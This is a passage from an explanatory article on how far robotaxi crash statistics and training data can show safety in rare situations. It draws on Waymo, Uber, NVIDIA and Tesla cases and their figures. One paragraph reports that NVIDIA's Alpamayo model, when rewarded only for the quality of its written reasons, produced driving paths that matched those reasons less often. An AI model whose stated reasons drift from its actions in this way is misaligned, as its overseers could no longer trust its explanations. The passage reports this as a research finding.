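For a rare situation the bound is much looser. If a fleet has met some situation 3,000 times without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate there is below one in 1,000. A fleet that meets the situation 500 times a week could still fail once every two weeks. Waymo's whole history would include only about 27,000 miles of the invented roadworks. Even a perfect record there would put the upper bound at about 110 injury crashes per million miles, 11 times the human rate in that example. Showing that the cars were at least as good as people in the roadworks would take about three billion miles of ordinary driving, with no injuries on the roadworks miles.

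### Fatal crashes

Deaths are so rare that the same problem arises with the overall rate. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, asked how many miles autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. Their human benchmark was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it did no worse. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) estimated that 100 cars, more than any known fleet had then, would take over 12 years to cover that distance driving day and night, while 10,000 cars would take six weeks.

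Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers is harder if it has had fatal crashes than if it has had none. To show that its death rate is 20% below the human one, the fleet has to distinguish a modest difference from chance. Over a distance in which human drivers would have E deaths, the fleet would expect 0.8 × E, with a standard deviation of about the square root of 0.8 × E. The usual threshold for 95% confidence in one direction is 1.645 standard deviations, and the gap of 0.2 × E reaches it when E is about 54. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes roughly five billion miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the researchers' estimate as 225 years, which matches five billion miles for the fleet of a hundred cars.

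Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not supply enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the vehicles went on sale. Rarer outcomes and smaller improvements take more miles to detect. People cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so four million miles without an injury would already have been informative. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is also far easier to detect than a 20% reduction would be. Fleets have also grown, and Waymo drove about 51 million miles between April and June 2026. At that pace, it would take 16 months to drive 275 million miles.

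So what do its miles now show about deaths? The Los Angeles Times names three fatal crashes involving a Waymo vehicle, though its list is not an official count:

- In San Francisco, a car crashed into several vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*, a less authoritative source, dates this to January 19, 2025, and describes a speeding Tesla running into cars stopped at a red light.
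- In Arizona in 2025, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo, landed in the road and died of the injuries.
- In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, as police told CBS News in *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

The Waymo does not appear to have been at fault in any of these crashes. The 271.3 million miles were driven in five cities through June. The Dallas crash happened later and outside those cities, so two fatal crashes occurred during those miles.

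A fair comparison counts human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes the same way, regardless of blame. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 such vehicles in about 222 billion miles on surface streets in four of Waymo's cities, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is twice Kalra and Paddock's benchmark, partly because one death often involves two or more vehicles. At 2.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about six vehicles in fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. Waymo had two, but even at the human rate, two or fewer would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The 95% interval runs from 96% below the human rate to about 20% above it, so the difference is not yet statistically significant.

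The interval could soon fall entirely below the human rate. That would happen at about 330 million miles with no further fatal crash in these cities, or at about 400 million with one more.

Leaving out the two crashes because Waymo did not cause them would not necessarily make the comparison more conclusive. Waymo would then have none, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles. But the human figure also includes blameless drivers, and one would have to remove them too. If they made up half of the total, the human rate would also be 1.1, the same as Waymo's upper bound.

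Waymo also cites simulations in which it reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the crashes that people have, but it can't reveal a fatal crash that a Waymo would cause and a person would not, because the sample contains only crashes between human drivers.

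### Old miles, new software and new roads

All of these calculations assume that one unchanging driver drove all the miles, but Waymo's total covers several years and many software releases. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), a study of how to set insurance prices for such fleets, treats every release as a sudden change in the risk. Human drivers as a group change slowly, so last year's claims are a decent guide to this year's, whereas a software update can change how every car in the fleet behaves.

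A long record can therefore hide a recent change for the worse. Suppose a new release doubled Waymo's injury-crash rate and drove ten million miles, which would take between two and three weeks at the pace of spring 2026. It would have about 13 injury crashes, where the old software would have had seven. The cumulative rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 injury crashes per million miles. The problem would be much easier to spot in the new release's record alone, although 13 crashes instead of seven could occasionally be bad luck.

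Waymo's reasons for pooling its releases are sensible but limited. Splitting the miles makes each result less certain, and safety researchers routinely pool data, as in studies of automatic emergency braking across several manufacturers. Recent miles also carry the most weight, with more than a third of the total coming from the first half of 2026. Waymo says it tests each new release before deploying it and treats the crash record as a check on that process. On this view, a long run of safe releases is a reason to trust the next one, even if the software is different. Teoh and colleagues see some support for this because studies from 2017 and 2024 found reductions similar in size to theirs, even as the technology and service area changed.

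Jang's study tries to work out how far one city's crash record can be used to judge another's. It uses a method long used by insurers, in which the estimate for a city is a weighted average of its own record and the whole fleet's. The city's own record gets more weight as its crashes accumulate. If a city's own rate is 0.9, the fleet's is 0.6 and the city's weight is 0.3, the estimate is 0.69. With 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four cities, the cities' weights were between 0.12 and 0.46, so more than half of each estimate came from the fleet's record, even for cities where Waymo had driven for years.

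Pooling in this way predicted crashes much better than treating each city separately, so experience carries over between cities to some extent. Jang also tried giving more weight to cities with similar streets, but estimates that it would take about twelve cities to tell whether this helps. The preprint uses every reported crash, including very minor ones. Injury crashes are fewer, so each city's own record of them would get even less weight.

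How much of a robotaxi's safety advantage carries over to a new city probably depends on where the advantage comes from. A robotaxi never drives drunk and watches every side of the car wherever it operates, but its ability to read unfamiliar junctions or local styles of roadworks may not carry over as well. A short record in the new city may not settle the question. Teoh and colleagues put Waymo's crash rate in Austin 3% above that of human drivers, but Waymo had only two crashes there in about half a million miles, so its true rate could have been anywhere from 0.4 to 13 per million miles. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that a comparison of crashes per mile is valid only if the geography, operating conditions and operational design domain also match.

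Even the time of day can affect a safety record. Tesla recently extended its robotaxi hours in Austin from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. Asked why it could not run later, Elon Musk said the company was still working on not running over pets that are hard to see at night. A record from before 11 p.m. gives little evidence of how the cars would do at 2 a.m.

Freeways are the most important case so far. Waymo built its record mostly on city streets, where speeds and lane closures are different. After California's ban, Waymo suspended freeway driving everywhere, including in Miami (CBS News, *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*). The company did not wait for evidence of the same failures in each city, presumably because its cars run much the same software everywhere.

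## Why rare situations are hard to learn from driving data

A robotaxi learns most of its driving from examples, and rare situations provide few of them. Fleets record millions of miles a week, and those recordings probably contain a few odd lane closures, but a few examples among millions have very little effect on what a neural network learns. Some situations are in no recording at all, so engineers can't fix failures in them by training the software on more recorded examples.

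### The curse of rarity

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer takes a batch of examples and works out which small changes to the parameters would improve the network's output on each one. It averages the results to estimate the gradient, the best direction for the next change. Then it takes a small step in that direction and repeats the process with another batch.

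Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, examine what happens to this average when hardly any of the examples involve danger. If Y is one example's contribution to the gradient for a single parameter, the estimate from n examples is

estimate = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₙ) / n

Suppose only a fraction p of the examples, the rare ones, are informative. The ordinary ones push the parameter up and down at random, and these pushes cancel out in the long run. Replacing every ordinary contribution with zero would therefore remove a lot of noise without changing the expected result. Liu and Feng prove that the variance of the original estimate is at least 1/p times that of the estimate with the zeros, provided that ordinary and rare contributions are typically of similar size.

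Take p as one in a million, and let each informative example contribute +1 while each ordinary one contributes +1 or −1 at random. Four million examples would include about four informative ones, which add up to 4. The ordinary ones add up to a random total whose typical size is the square root of four million, or 2,000, so the 4 is lost in the noise. The useful part grows in proportion to n and the noise only with its square root. For the useful part to be twice the noise, we need

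p × n = 2√n, so n = 4/p² = 4 trillion examples

Collecting the required examples at one per second would take more than a billion hours of driving. If the contributions from ordinary driving were set to zero, four million examples would be enough, or about 1,100 hours.

The factor of a million is closer to a worst case than a forecast for real training. Liu and Feng say that they chose their assumptions to keep the analysis simple, and that the one about similar sizes holds best at the start of training. Once a network drives well in ordinary traffic, ordinary examples should lead to smaller changes and add less noise. They also help with rare situations, since a network that has learned to detect pedestrians on sunny afternoons has learned part of what it needs to detect them in fog.

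Learning from dangerous situations gets harder as cars improve, because a safer car has fewer of them to learn from. Machine-learning researchers have methods for training on unbalanced data, but according to Liu and Feng these usually handle ratios of common to rare examples below 1,000 to one. In safety-critical perception the ratio often exceeds a million to one.

### What imitation leaves out

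Much of a driving network's training is imitation. The network receives the first few seconds of a recorded scene and outputs a path, and the training process penalises any difference from what the human driver did next. During this training, the recording supplies the car's true position at every step, but on the road the network must continue from wherever its last decision put the car.

A car travelling at 25 mph and pointing half a degree away from the correct line will be about 30 centimetres off after three seconds. Human drivers usually correct such a drift early, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of a car returning from well off its line. A network trained on these recordings has little data for that situation, so its next output is likely to be worse.

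These errors can build up quickly. Suppose a car has a one in 1,000 chance of making an error in each step of a tenth of a second. Over ten seconds, it will spend an average of 0.1 steps in error if it always recovers at once, but about five if it never recovers. Over 20 seconds without recovery, the average rises to about 19.

For this reason, engineers distinguish between open-loop and closed-loop tests. An open-loop test compares the network's proposed path with a recording, and the proposal has no effect on what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the network controls a real or simulated car, so its actions affect the situations it faces next. In *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* (2026), NVIDIA, which sells hardware and software for self-driving cars, presents closed-loop training as a way to expose "compounding errors" that fixed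 datasets miss.

A network can also match recorded driving by extending the car's past motion instead of responding to the road. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *WOD-E2E* that this method can score well on nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, without any camera images. It works because a car going straight at 30 mph usually continues to do so, but it fails when something unusual requires the driver to brake.

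Roadworks could produce a similar mistake. If most of the recorded drivers who slow down for cones are also in a queue, a network might learn to respond to the brake lights ahead and ignore the cones. Both rules fit the recordings equally well, but the brake-light rule fails on an empty road at night.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), an NVIDIA paper on a driving model that writes out reasons for its decisions, gives a similar example. After imitation training alone, the model drove through a construction area and wrote that it was following the red car ahead and not reacting to any obstacle. After further training with rewards, it mentioned the cones and moved to the right to avoid the barriers. The researchers picked this scene as an illustration, so it can't show how common the mistake is.

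Liu and Feng note that people typically learn to drive with less than a hundred hours of training. Learners also bring knowledge from outside driving, so someone who has never seen a coned-off lane would slow down for the cones even if there was no queue.

### How much is still unseen

More driving does turn up new kinds of situation, but at a falling rate. The statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a simple way to estimate how much is still missing:

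chance that the next encounter is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ all encounters so far

This works because, when one encounter is removed from the log at random, its kind will be missing from the rest only if the log contained that kind exactly once. The share of encounters whose kind appears only once therefore indicates how often the next encounter will be of a new kind.

The earlier illustration had a thousand kinds of odd situation, each occurring once in ten million miles. Now add 100,000 rarer kinds, each occurring once in a billion miles. The fleet meets 200 odd situations per million miles, half from each group, and its log would on average look like this:

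| Miles driven | Odd encounters | Kinds seen exactly once | Chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 2,000 | 1,360 | 68% |
| 100 million | 20,000 | 9,050 | 45% |
| 1 billion | 200,000 | 36,800 | 18% |

By 100 million miles, the fleet has met nearly all the more common kinds, and almost everything new comes from the rarer group. Getting from 68% to 45% takes 90 million miles, and getting from 45% to 18% takes another 900 million, or more than four years at Waymo's pace in spring 2026.

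The answer depends on how finely one sorts the encounters. Filing every lane closure under "roadworks" produces far fewer kinds of situation than separating closures by layout. The method also assumes that the future resembles the past, so it would not have predicted electric scooters. Good's estimate covers kinds of situation that nobody has met, some of which the car may handle well, whereas the rule of three limits how often a known failure can happen.

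How many unseen situations a network would handle depends on whether it can deal with new combinations of familiar things. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that networks trained on more data gain some of this ability. If that is right, the share of unseen situations overstates the danger, because a network could handle some of them. But the curse of rarity means that a network may learn almost nothing from a situation it has seen only once.

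### What more data and computing buy

Waymo has measured how its driving models improve with scale. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 networks on a dataset of 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Each network saw five seconds of a scene and predicted the next 11. The best achievable prediction error followed this pattern as the amount of computing, C, increased:

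error = a × C^(−b) + constant

Each tenfold increase in computing power removes the same proportion of the error above the constant, so the absolute gains keep shrinking. Using ten times the computing power well requires about 2.8 times as many training examples and a network about 4.3 times as large. The constant may reflect how unpredictable traffic is, but the researchers also suspect other causes, such as the limited dataset or information lost between perception and prediction.

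They then tested the networks in closed loop, in 30-second simulated scenes where some road users replayed their recorded movements and others could react. Failures fell in a similar way as computing increased, again towards a floor. A "failure" included causing a collision and going much farther or less far than the human driver did, so the result measures resemblance to human driving as well as safety. It also combines a varied set of scenes into a single total, so it can't show whether the networks improved as fast in the rarest kinds of scene as in the rest.

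Other studies give less clear evidence that gains on recordings carry over to closed loop. The 2024 scaling study found a power law on recorded data but a different pattern in closed loop, and concluded that the mix of training data matters greatly. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) used between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving, tested models both on recordings and in closed loop, and found that larger models improved faster once data was plentiful. Baniodeh and colleagues think earlier studies often saw no connection because they compared models that differed in many respects at once. That may be part of the explanation, but it still isn't safe to assume that a model with a better score on recordings drives better.

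### Finding and making rare examples

Because ordinary miles teach so little about rare situations, it makes sense to search driving logs for them. Xu and colleagues at Waymo did this to build a public dataset of 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long. They used written rules and Google's Gemini model to find situations such as a worker directing traffic, a cyclist losing control or an animal on the road. In a trial on 6.39 million miles of logs, the search picked out 6,888 miles. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total.

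That is rare, but someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would still cover about four such miles. The one-in-a-million event is several hundred times rarer. Searching also works best for things somebody has thought to describe, although the researchers selected some clips by hand.

To score models on these clips, trained raters gave three possible paths in each scene a score out of ten, deducting points for danger, illegality, slow reactions, needless braking and inefficiency. A model's path gets the score of the rated path it matches best, reduced if the match is poor, but never below 4. This makes more sense than measuring distance from the recorded driver's path, since there may be several good ways around a fallen scooter. On the public leaderboard, some models that stayed close to the recorded path scored poorly under this scheme, and some that strayed further from it scored well.

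Training on the long-tail clips raised the score of Waymo's simple baseline model from 7.14 to 7.22. Adding more camera views and sampling several possible paths raised it to 7.39. Poutine, the best of the leaderboard models that Xu and colleagues describe, was trained with the raters' scheme itself as the reward and scored 7.99 on a separate test set. All of these are open-loop results on recorded data, so they show that models can choose better paths in unusual scenes, but not that a car following those paths would get through safely.

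Liu and Feng's analysis suggests selecting data differently, by keeping the dangerous moments and discarding the rest. Even a recording that ends in a crash may be mostly ordinary driving, with nothing for the network to learn until someone makes a dangerous move. In the preprint version of their paper, Liu and Feng (2022) warn that crashes alone are not enough, because the network also needs near misses to learn what worked as well as what failed.

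A team led by the University of Michigan, where Liu works, tried this. In its simulations, near misses were a thousand times more common than crashes, so including them provided many more useful examples. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* reports a 90% improvement in a vehicle's safety performance at Mcity, the university's test facility. This result is better evidence than a score on recordings because it comes from track testing. But the announcement gives no crash counts, so the 90% is hard to interpret, and a test facility contains only the situations that researchers set up.

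Liu also describes a "seesaw problem". Engineers find a fault and train the network on variations of it, and then another form of the same fault, or a new fault, appears. All of a network's behaviour depends on shared parameters, so a change that helps in one situation can worsen its behaviour in another.

Developers can also generate situations that no car has recorded, for example by building a simulator in which other road users behave realistically, including making mistakes. Yan and colleagues (2023) did this for a single roundabout in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*. Their simulated traffic had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 in reality, and a realistic mix of crash types. They tested the traffic in closed loop, with simulated vehicles reacting to one another, but this did not test a self-driving car trained on it.

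World models are networks that generate what a car's sensors would detect next, given what the car does. In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced one called OmniDreams, intended for closed-loop simulation of rare situations at scale. It could supply many more versions of a scene than any fleet would record. But a world model also learns from data, and few recordings show road workers reacting to a car that has just driven into their closed lane. At the roundabout, the researchers could compare their simulator with five years of police reports. Most rare situations have no such record, so a generated scene may look convincing and still get people's behaviour wrong.

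### Models that write out their reasons

The other main approach gives the network some of the general knowledge people bring to driving. Alpamayo-R1 starts from a vision-language model and learns to write a short explanation before choosing a path, for example that it is moving right because of construction barriers. NVIDIA trained it on 80,000 hours of driving, then on 700,000 clips with explanations that link a decision to something visible in the scene.

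On recordings of difficult situations, explanations brought the model's best path about 12% closer to the human driver's. The model generated six paths for each scene, and the best was on average 0.87 metres from the driver's path over six seconds, compared with 0.99 metres for the same kind of model without explanations.

The closed-loop evidence is weaker. NVIDIA ran both versions in 75 difficult simulated scenes of 20 seconds each. The model with explanations left the road in 11% of the scenes and the model without them did so in 17%, a difference of about five scenes. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% of scenes to 3%, or roughly from three scenes to two, which is well within the margin of error. The distance driven between close encounters that were the car's fault rose only from 0.86 to 0.87 kilometres. Other road users followed their recorded paths whatever the car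 did, so the test could not show how they would respond to an odd manoeuvre.

A good explanation does not guarantee good driving either. When the researchers rewarded the model only for the quality of its reasons, another AI model rated those reasons 4.5 out of 5, up from 3.1. But the share of cases where the planned path matched the written reason fell from 62% to 53%. Adding a reward for agreement between the two raised that share to 85%. With a further reward for safe paths, the rate of close encounters fell to 3.7%, from 6.9% before any of this training, though these figures come from recorded scenes.

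NVIDIA's newer models do better in closed-loop simulation. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026) reports scores from its simulator, based on the distance driven between incidents, of 0.73 for the first Alpamayo model, 1.37 for version 1.5 and 1.50 for Alpamayo 2 Super, which was tested on 913 scenes. Alpamayo 2 Super has more than three times as many parameters as version 1.5, but the margins of error on their scores overlap.

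The gain was also small, from 0.414 to 0.433, on NVIDIA's test of reasoning about unfamiliar situations in recorded scenes. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 0.502. That higher score fits the idea that broad knowledge helps with unfamiliar scenes, although the test does not require a model to steer a car.

Because models this large are slow, NVIDIA intends its Alpamayo models to run in data centres, where they can label recordings and train smaller networks for use on the road. The smaller networks learn from the large model's outputs on a chosen set of scenes, so they too may have little training on situations missing from that set.

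## Objects the vehicle does not recognise in time

Gaps in training data first cause problems in perception. A chain hung across the entrance to a car park rarely appears in driving data, but a human driver who sees it will stop. A robotaxi has to detect the chain and classify it as an obstacle early enough to brake.

### From sensor readings to a tracked object

To recognise an object, the vehicle must first pick it up with its sensors. A lidar sends out pulses at fixed angles, so the gaps between them widen with distance. If neighbouring scan lines are a tenth of a degree apart, the gap is under 2 centimetres at 10 metres and about 9 centimetres at 50 metres. At long range, a chain as thick as a finger can hang mostly between two lines and return only a few points. In a camera image, it may be about a pixel thick and the same grey as the road.

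Detection software then groups the readings into candidate objects. It has to discard stray points caused by rain, dust and exhaust fumes, and it may discard the few points from the chain with them.

Next, the vehicle's classifier typically divides a total score of 1 among a fixed list of classes, such as car, pedestrian, cyclist and sign. If the list has no class for chains, the classifier may spread low scores over several classes or give a high score to the wrong one, as when a detector labels an electric scooter rider a pedestrian. Many lists include a class for "other" objects, but the classifier still has to learn from examples what belongs in it.

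The system ignores any candidate whose score falls below a confidence threshold. It tracks the rest by linking detections from one moment to the next, which is how it works out their speed. To avoid reacting to a flicker, a tracker may wait for several detections in a row. If it needs three, and the detector finds the object in a share p of frames, the average wait is

frames = (1 − p³) / ((1 − p) × p³)

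At ten frames a second, an object that the detector finds in 90% of frames takes about 0.4 seconds to confirm. At 60% it takes 0.9 seconds, and at 30% about five seconds. A car at 25 mph travels 58 metres in that time, though it could brake to a stop in about 9 metres. It may therefore hit an object such as a chain after detecting it many times, because it has not yet confirmed that the object is there.

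When developers train these steps together, as Waymo does, the system may have no separate classifier or tracker to inspect, but it still has to determine from incomplete sensor readings whether something is there.

### Why a lower threshold is not always safer

Lowering the threshold finds more real objects, but it also makes the car brake for things that are not there. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles and passes 100 unusual obstacles. It also meets many thousands of patches of steam, spray and reflected light that briefly resemble obstacles. The car brakes for anything that scores above the threshold, with these invented results:

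| Threshold | Real obstacles missed | Needless braking | Expected injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 20 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 200 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2,000 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 20,000 | 4.04 |

The last column is based on the assumption that one in 50 missed obstacles leads to an injury, as does one in 5,000 needless stops, usually because the car behind hits the robotaxi. Of the four thresholds, 0.7 results in the fewest injuries, even though the car misses a fifth of the obstacles. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would let the car detect 12 more obstacles and prevent 0.24 injuries, but the 1,800 extra stops would cause 0.36.

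More generally, let p be the probability that the object is real, M the expected harm from ignoring a real one and F the expected harm from braking for nothing. Braking is better when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M)

Given the figures above, the car should brake whenever the object is more than about 1% likely to be real. But an object's score can be much higher than its probability of being real. Of the 1,812 extra candidates that score between 0.5 and 0.7, only 12, or 0.7%, are real. Engineers can correct scores to match real probabilities, but they need examples, and they have few for rare objects.

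The best threshold also depends on what counts as harm. If ignoring a chain injured someone only once in 5,000 times, M would equal F, and the car should brake only for chains that are more likely real than not. A developer who counted only injuries would then accept many broken chains and dented cars.

Developers can reduce the trade-off by having the car slow gently when it is unsure about an object. Gentle slowing is less likely than hard braking to cause a rear-end crash, and it gives the sensors more time.

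### Detecting an object without naming it

A car can avoid an object without identifying it. Some methods give each part of an image an outlier score, which is high where the part doesn't fit any known class well. Others use geometry and treat anything that rises above the road surface as an obstacle. Vision-language models are slower, but they can sometimes describe objects that are missing from the driving data.

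A network can be confident about a wrong label, which keeps the outlier score low. Geometric detection works well for a sofa on the road, but it can miss something as thin as a chain and can stop the car unnecessarily for a drifting plastic bag. The system must therefore also estimate whether hitting the object would do any damage.

Researchers often measure methods for detecting unknown objects by the share of ordinary road pixels they wrongly flag when they find 95% of the unknown objects' pixels. If an image contains a million pixels of ordinary road, a method that wrongly flags 1% of them flags 10,000. It would correctly flag about 2,400 pixels of an object 50 pixels wide and 50 high, so about four-fifths of the pixels it flags would be empty road. These tests also tend to use images chosen because they contain something odd. Nearly all the images from a working robotaxi contain nothing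 odd, so a larger share of its alarms would be false.

### The death in Tempe

A car can detect a person in good time and still fail to recognise the danger, as an early fatal crash showed. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, and a safety operator sat at the wheel.

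The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, reconstructed the sequence in its 2019 report. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was over 100 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph. Hard braking would have stopped the car in about 30 metres. But the software labelled her first as a vehicle, then as "other", then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to forecast her path.

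A person walks about seven metres in five seconds, so those positions would have shown that she was heading into the car's lane. Without them, the software often predicted that she would stay where she was. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The software registered a bicycle directly in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before the system reacted to such an emergency, because the company was worried about false alarms. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds were left, and the car hit Herzberg at about 39 mph.

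The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone as the probable cause, and it also blamed Uber's weak safety management. Uber later removed the delay and changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes. The crash involved a development vehicle in 2018, so it is poor evidence about today's robotaxis.

### The utility pole that the car did not avoid

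On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), its formal notice of the defect to NHTSA, covers 672 vehicles. Waymo entered "not reported" in the field for the cause, but its description of the defect is unusually specific. A collision could occur if four things were true together:

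- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a "low damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for instance during a pullover.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car keep away.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do, which a car needs in some form to tell a pole from a plastic bag. If so, the car had detected the pole but misjudged the harm of hitting it.

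The conditions may also explain why testing missed the problem. If each held at one pole in 20, independently of the others, all four would hold at one pole in 160,000. They are probably linked, though, since alleys often have no kerbs and poles stand where a car would pull over.

*The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on an autonomous-vehicle safety blog, argues that the software had correctly classified the pole, but that some setting marked all utility poles as acceptable to hit. The post presents part of this as speculation. Waymo's filing does not support the claim about all poles, because it treats the low score as a condition that had to be met, which suggests that some poles scored higher.

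The post also says that no mapping error was involved and that changing the map was only a workaround. But Waymo says the update brought areas near poles up to its own specifications, so the map seems to have fallen short of them in places. The post's claim that developers have to test every mode of driving is more convincing. The same car might have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble.

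Waymo fixed both parts, updating the software in all the cars by June 3 and the map by June 6. The map update helps where somebody has drawn the edge correctly, and the software update should also help elsewhere.

### Chains and gates

A year later, Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles because they had hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) gives much less detail about why, attributing the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded to the detection, and again listing the cause as "not reported". This description could cover almost anything from a thin chain that returned too few lidar points to a gate that the car detected but misjudged. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) is similarly broad, stating that the company's cars either failed to recognise freeway construction zones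 or gave priority to avoiding other hazards.

A car can detect a gate and still collide with it. In one crash report republished by the website Platform Aeronaut, a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, was approaching an open gate at 10 mph when the gate began to close and hit the car's doors. In another, a car slowed to 1 mph and moved left to avoid a closing gate, which still hit a sensor. The second car, at least, had detected the gate. Both reports date from August 2024, but it is unclear whether Waymo's recall counts them.

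News reports gave different numbers of collisions because they drew on different counts. NHTSA opened its investigation on May 13, 2024, with 22 incidents. According to its *Unexpected ADS behavior* (2024), 17 of these were crashes, and the list included collisions with parked cars and driving in the wrong lane. Ten days later, NHTSA added nine more incidents, including the utility pole collision, in its *Information Request ID PE24016-1* (2024). Waymo says that seven of the events in that letter involved chains or gates, and that it later told NHTSA about nine other collisions with such barriers, which are separate from the nine incidents NHTSA had added. Seven and nine make 16, the figure that Carrier Management (2025) used.

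| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 7 | Chain and gate collisions that NHTSA cited in May 2024 |
| 16 | Those seven and the nine other barrier collisions that Waymo disclosed |
| 22 | Incidents of every kind when the investigation opened |
| 31 | Those 22 and the nine incidents of every kind that NHTSA added |

InsideEVs wrote that NHTSA had opened the investigation because of seven collisions with gates and chains, which mixes up the first and third rows.

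In its best-known comment on the case, NHTSA wrote that several incidents involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". The agency was describing the list of 31 incidents, which includes parked cars and a utility pole, and did not say which objects it meant. The description seems fair for a closed gate in daylight. A thin, unmarked chain at night is harder to see, and people hit those too, though nobody has published how often.

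Nobody was hurt in any of the 16 collisions, so they don't count toward Waymo's injury-crash rate. Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. If all 16 cars were driverless, that is about one such collision every three million miles. The rate per encounter can't be calculated because there is no known count of how often its cars met a chain or gate and stopped correctly.

In *Information Request ID PE24016-2* (2024), NHTSA asked Waymo about both missed responses and false alarms. It also asked how Waymo deals with traffic control devices, including gates and chains on private property, that have moved since the company mapped the area. A gate that was open when Waymo made its map could cause this problem. NHTSA asked separately about a problem of predicting movement, in which the system detects normally stationary objects, such as those on a trailer, as moving.

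Waymo says it was already working on the barrier problem when NHTSA began to investigate. It released a software fix on November 7, 2024, and the whole fleet had it by December 26. The last of the 16 collisions happened on December 11, and Waymo does not say which release that car was running. It claims only that the new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. Waymo issued the formal recall in May 2025, after the cars had received the update.

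NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, citing the recalls and its own analysis of the data, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). By then it had found 367 reports, including 109 crashes and one injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. These totals cover every kind of incident investigated, so they do not show how many more chains or gates the cars hit.

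### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

The Uber and the Waymos all had cameras, radar and lidar, so more sensors do not by themselves prevent a wrong label or a poor response. Having several kinds of sensor helps most when one kind receives a bad signal. Low sun can wash out a camera image, while fog or dust reduces its contrast and also scatters lidar pulses. Radar works much better in fog and dust, but it gives a coarse picture and may miss small objects.

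If a camera and a radar each missed one vehicle in 100, independently, both would miss the same vehicle only once in 10,000. But if the car braked whenever either sensor reported something, it would also brake for the false alarms of both. Using only one type of sensor avoids having to decide which sensor is right when two types disagree, and cameras are cheap.

In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar from its cars' perception system in favour of cameras alone. It also added software meant to detect when the cameras cannot see well enough. NHTSA is investigating whether that software works in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which Tesla sells to private owners. FSD is driver assistance, unlike Tesla's robotaxi, which NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes as having an automated driving system. When visibility is poor, FSD can warn its driver, but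 a robotaxi has to slow down or stop by itself.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage, based on nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) says that in the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

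A vehicle ahead is among the most ordinary objects a driving system can meet, and the problem here was poor camera readings rather than an unusual object such as a chain. Software that does not detect that its cameras are impaired can fail to distinguish a road with a hidden car on it from an empty one.

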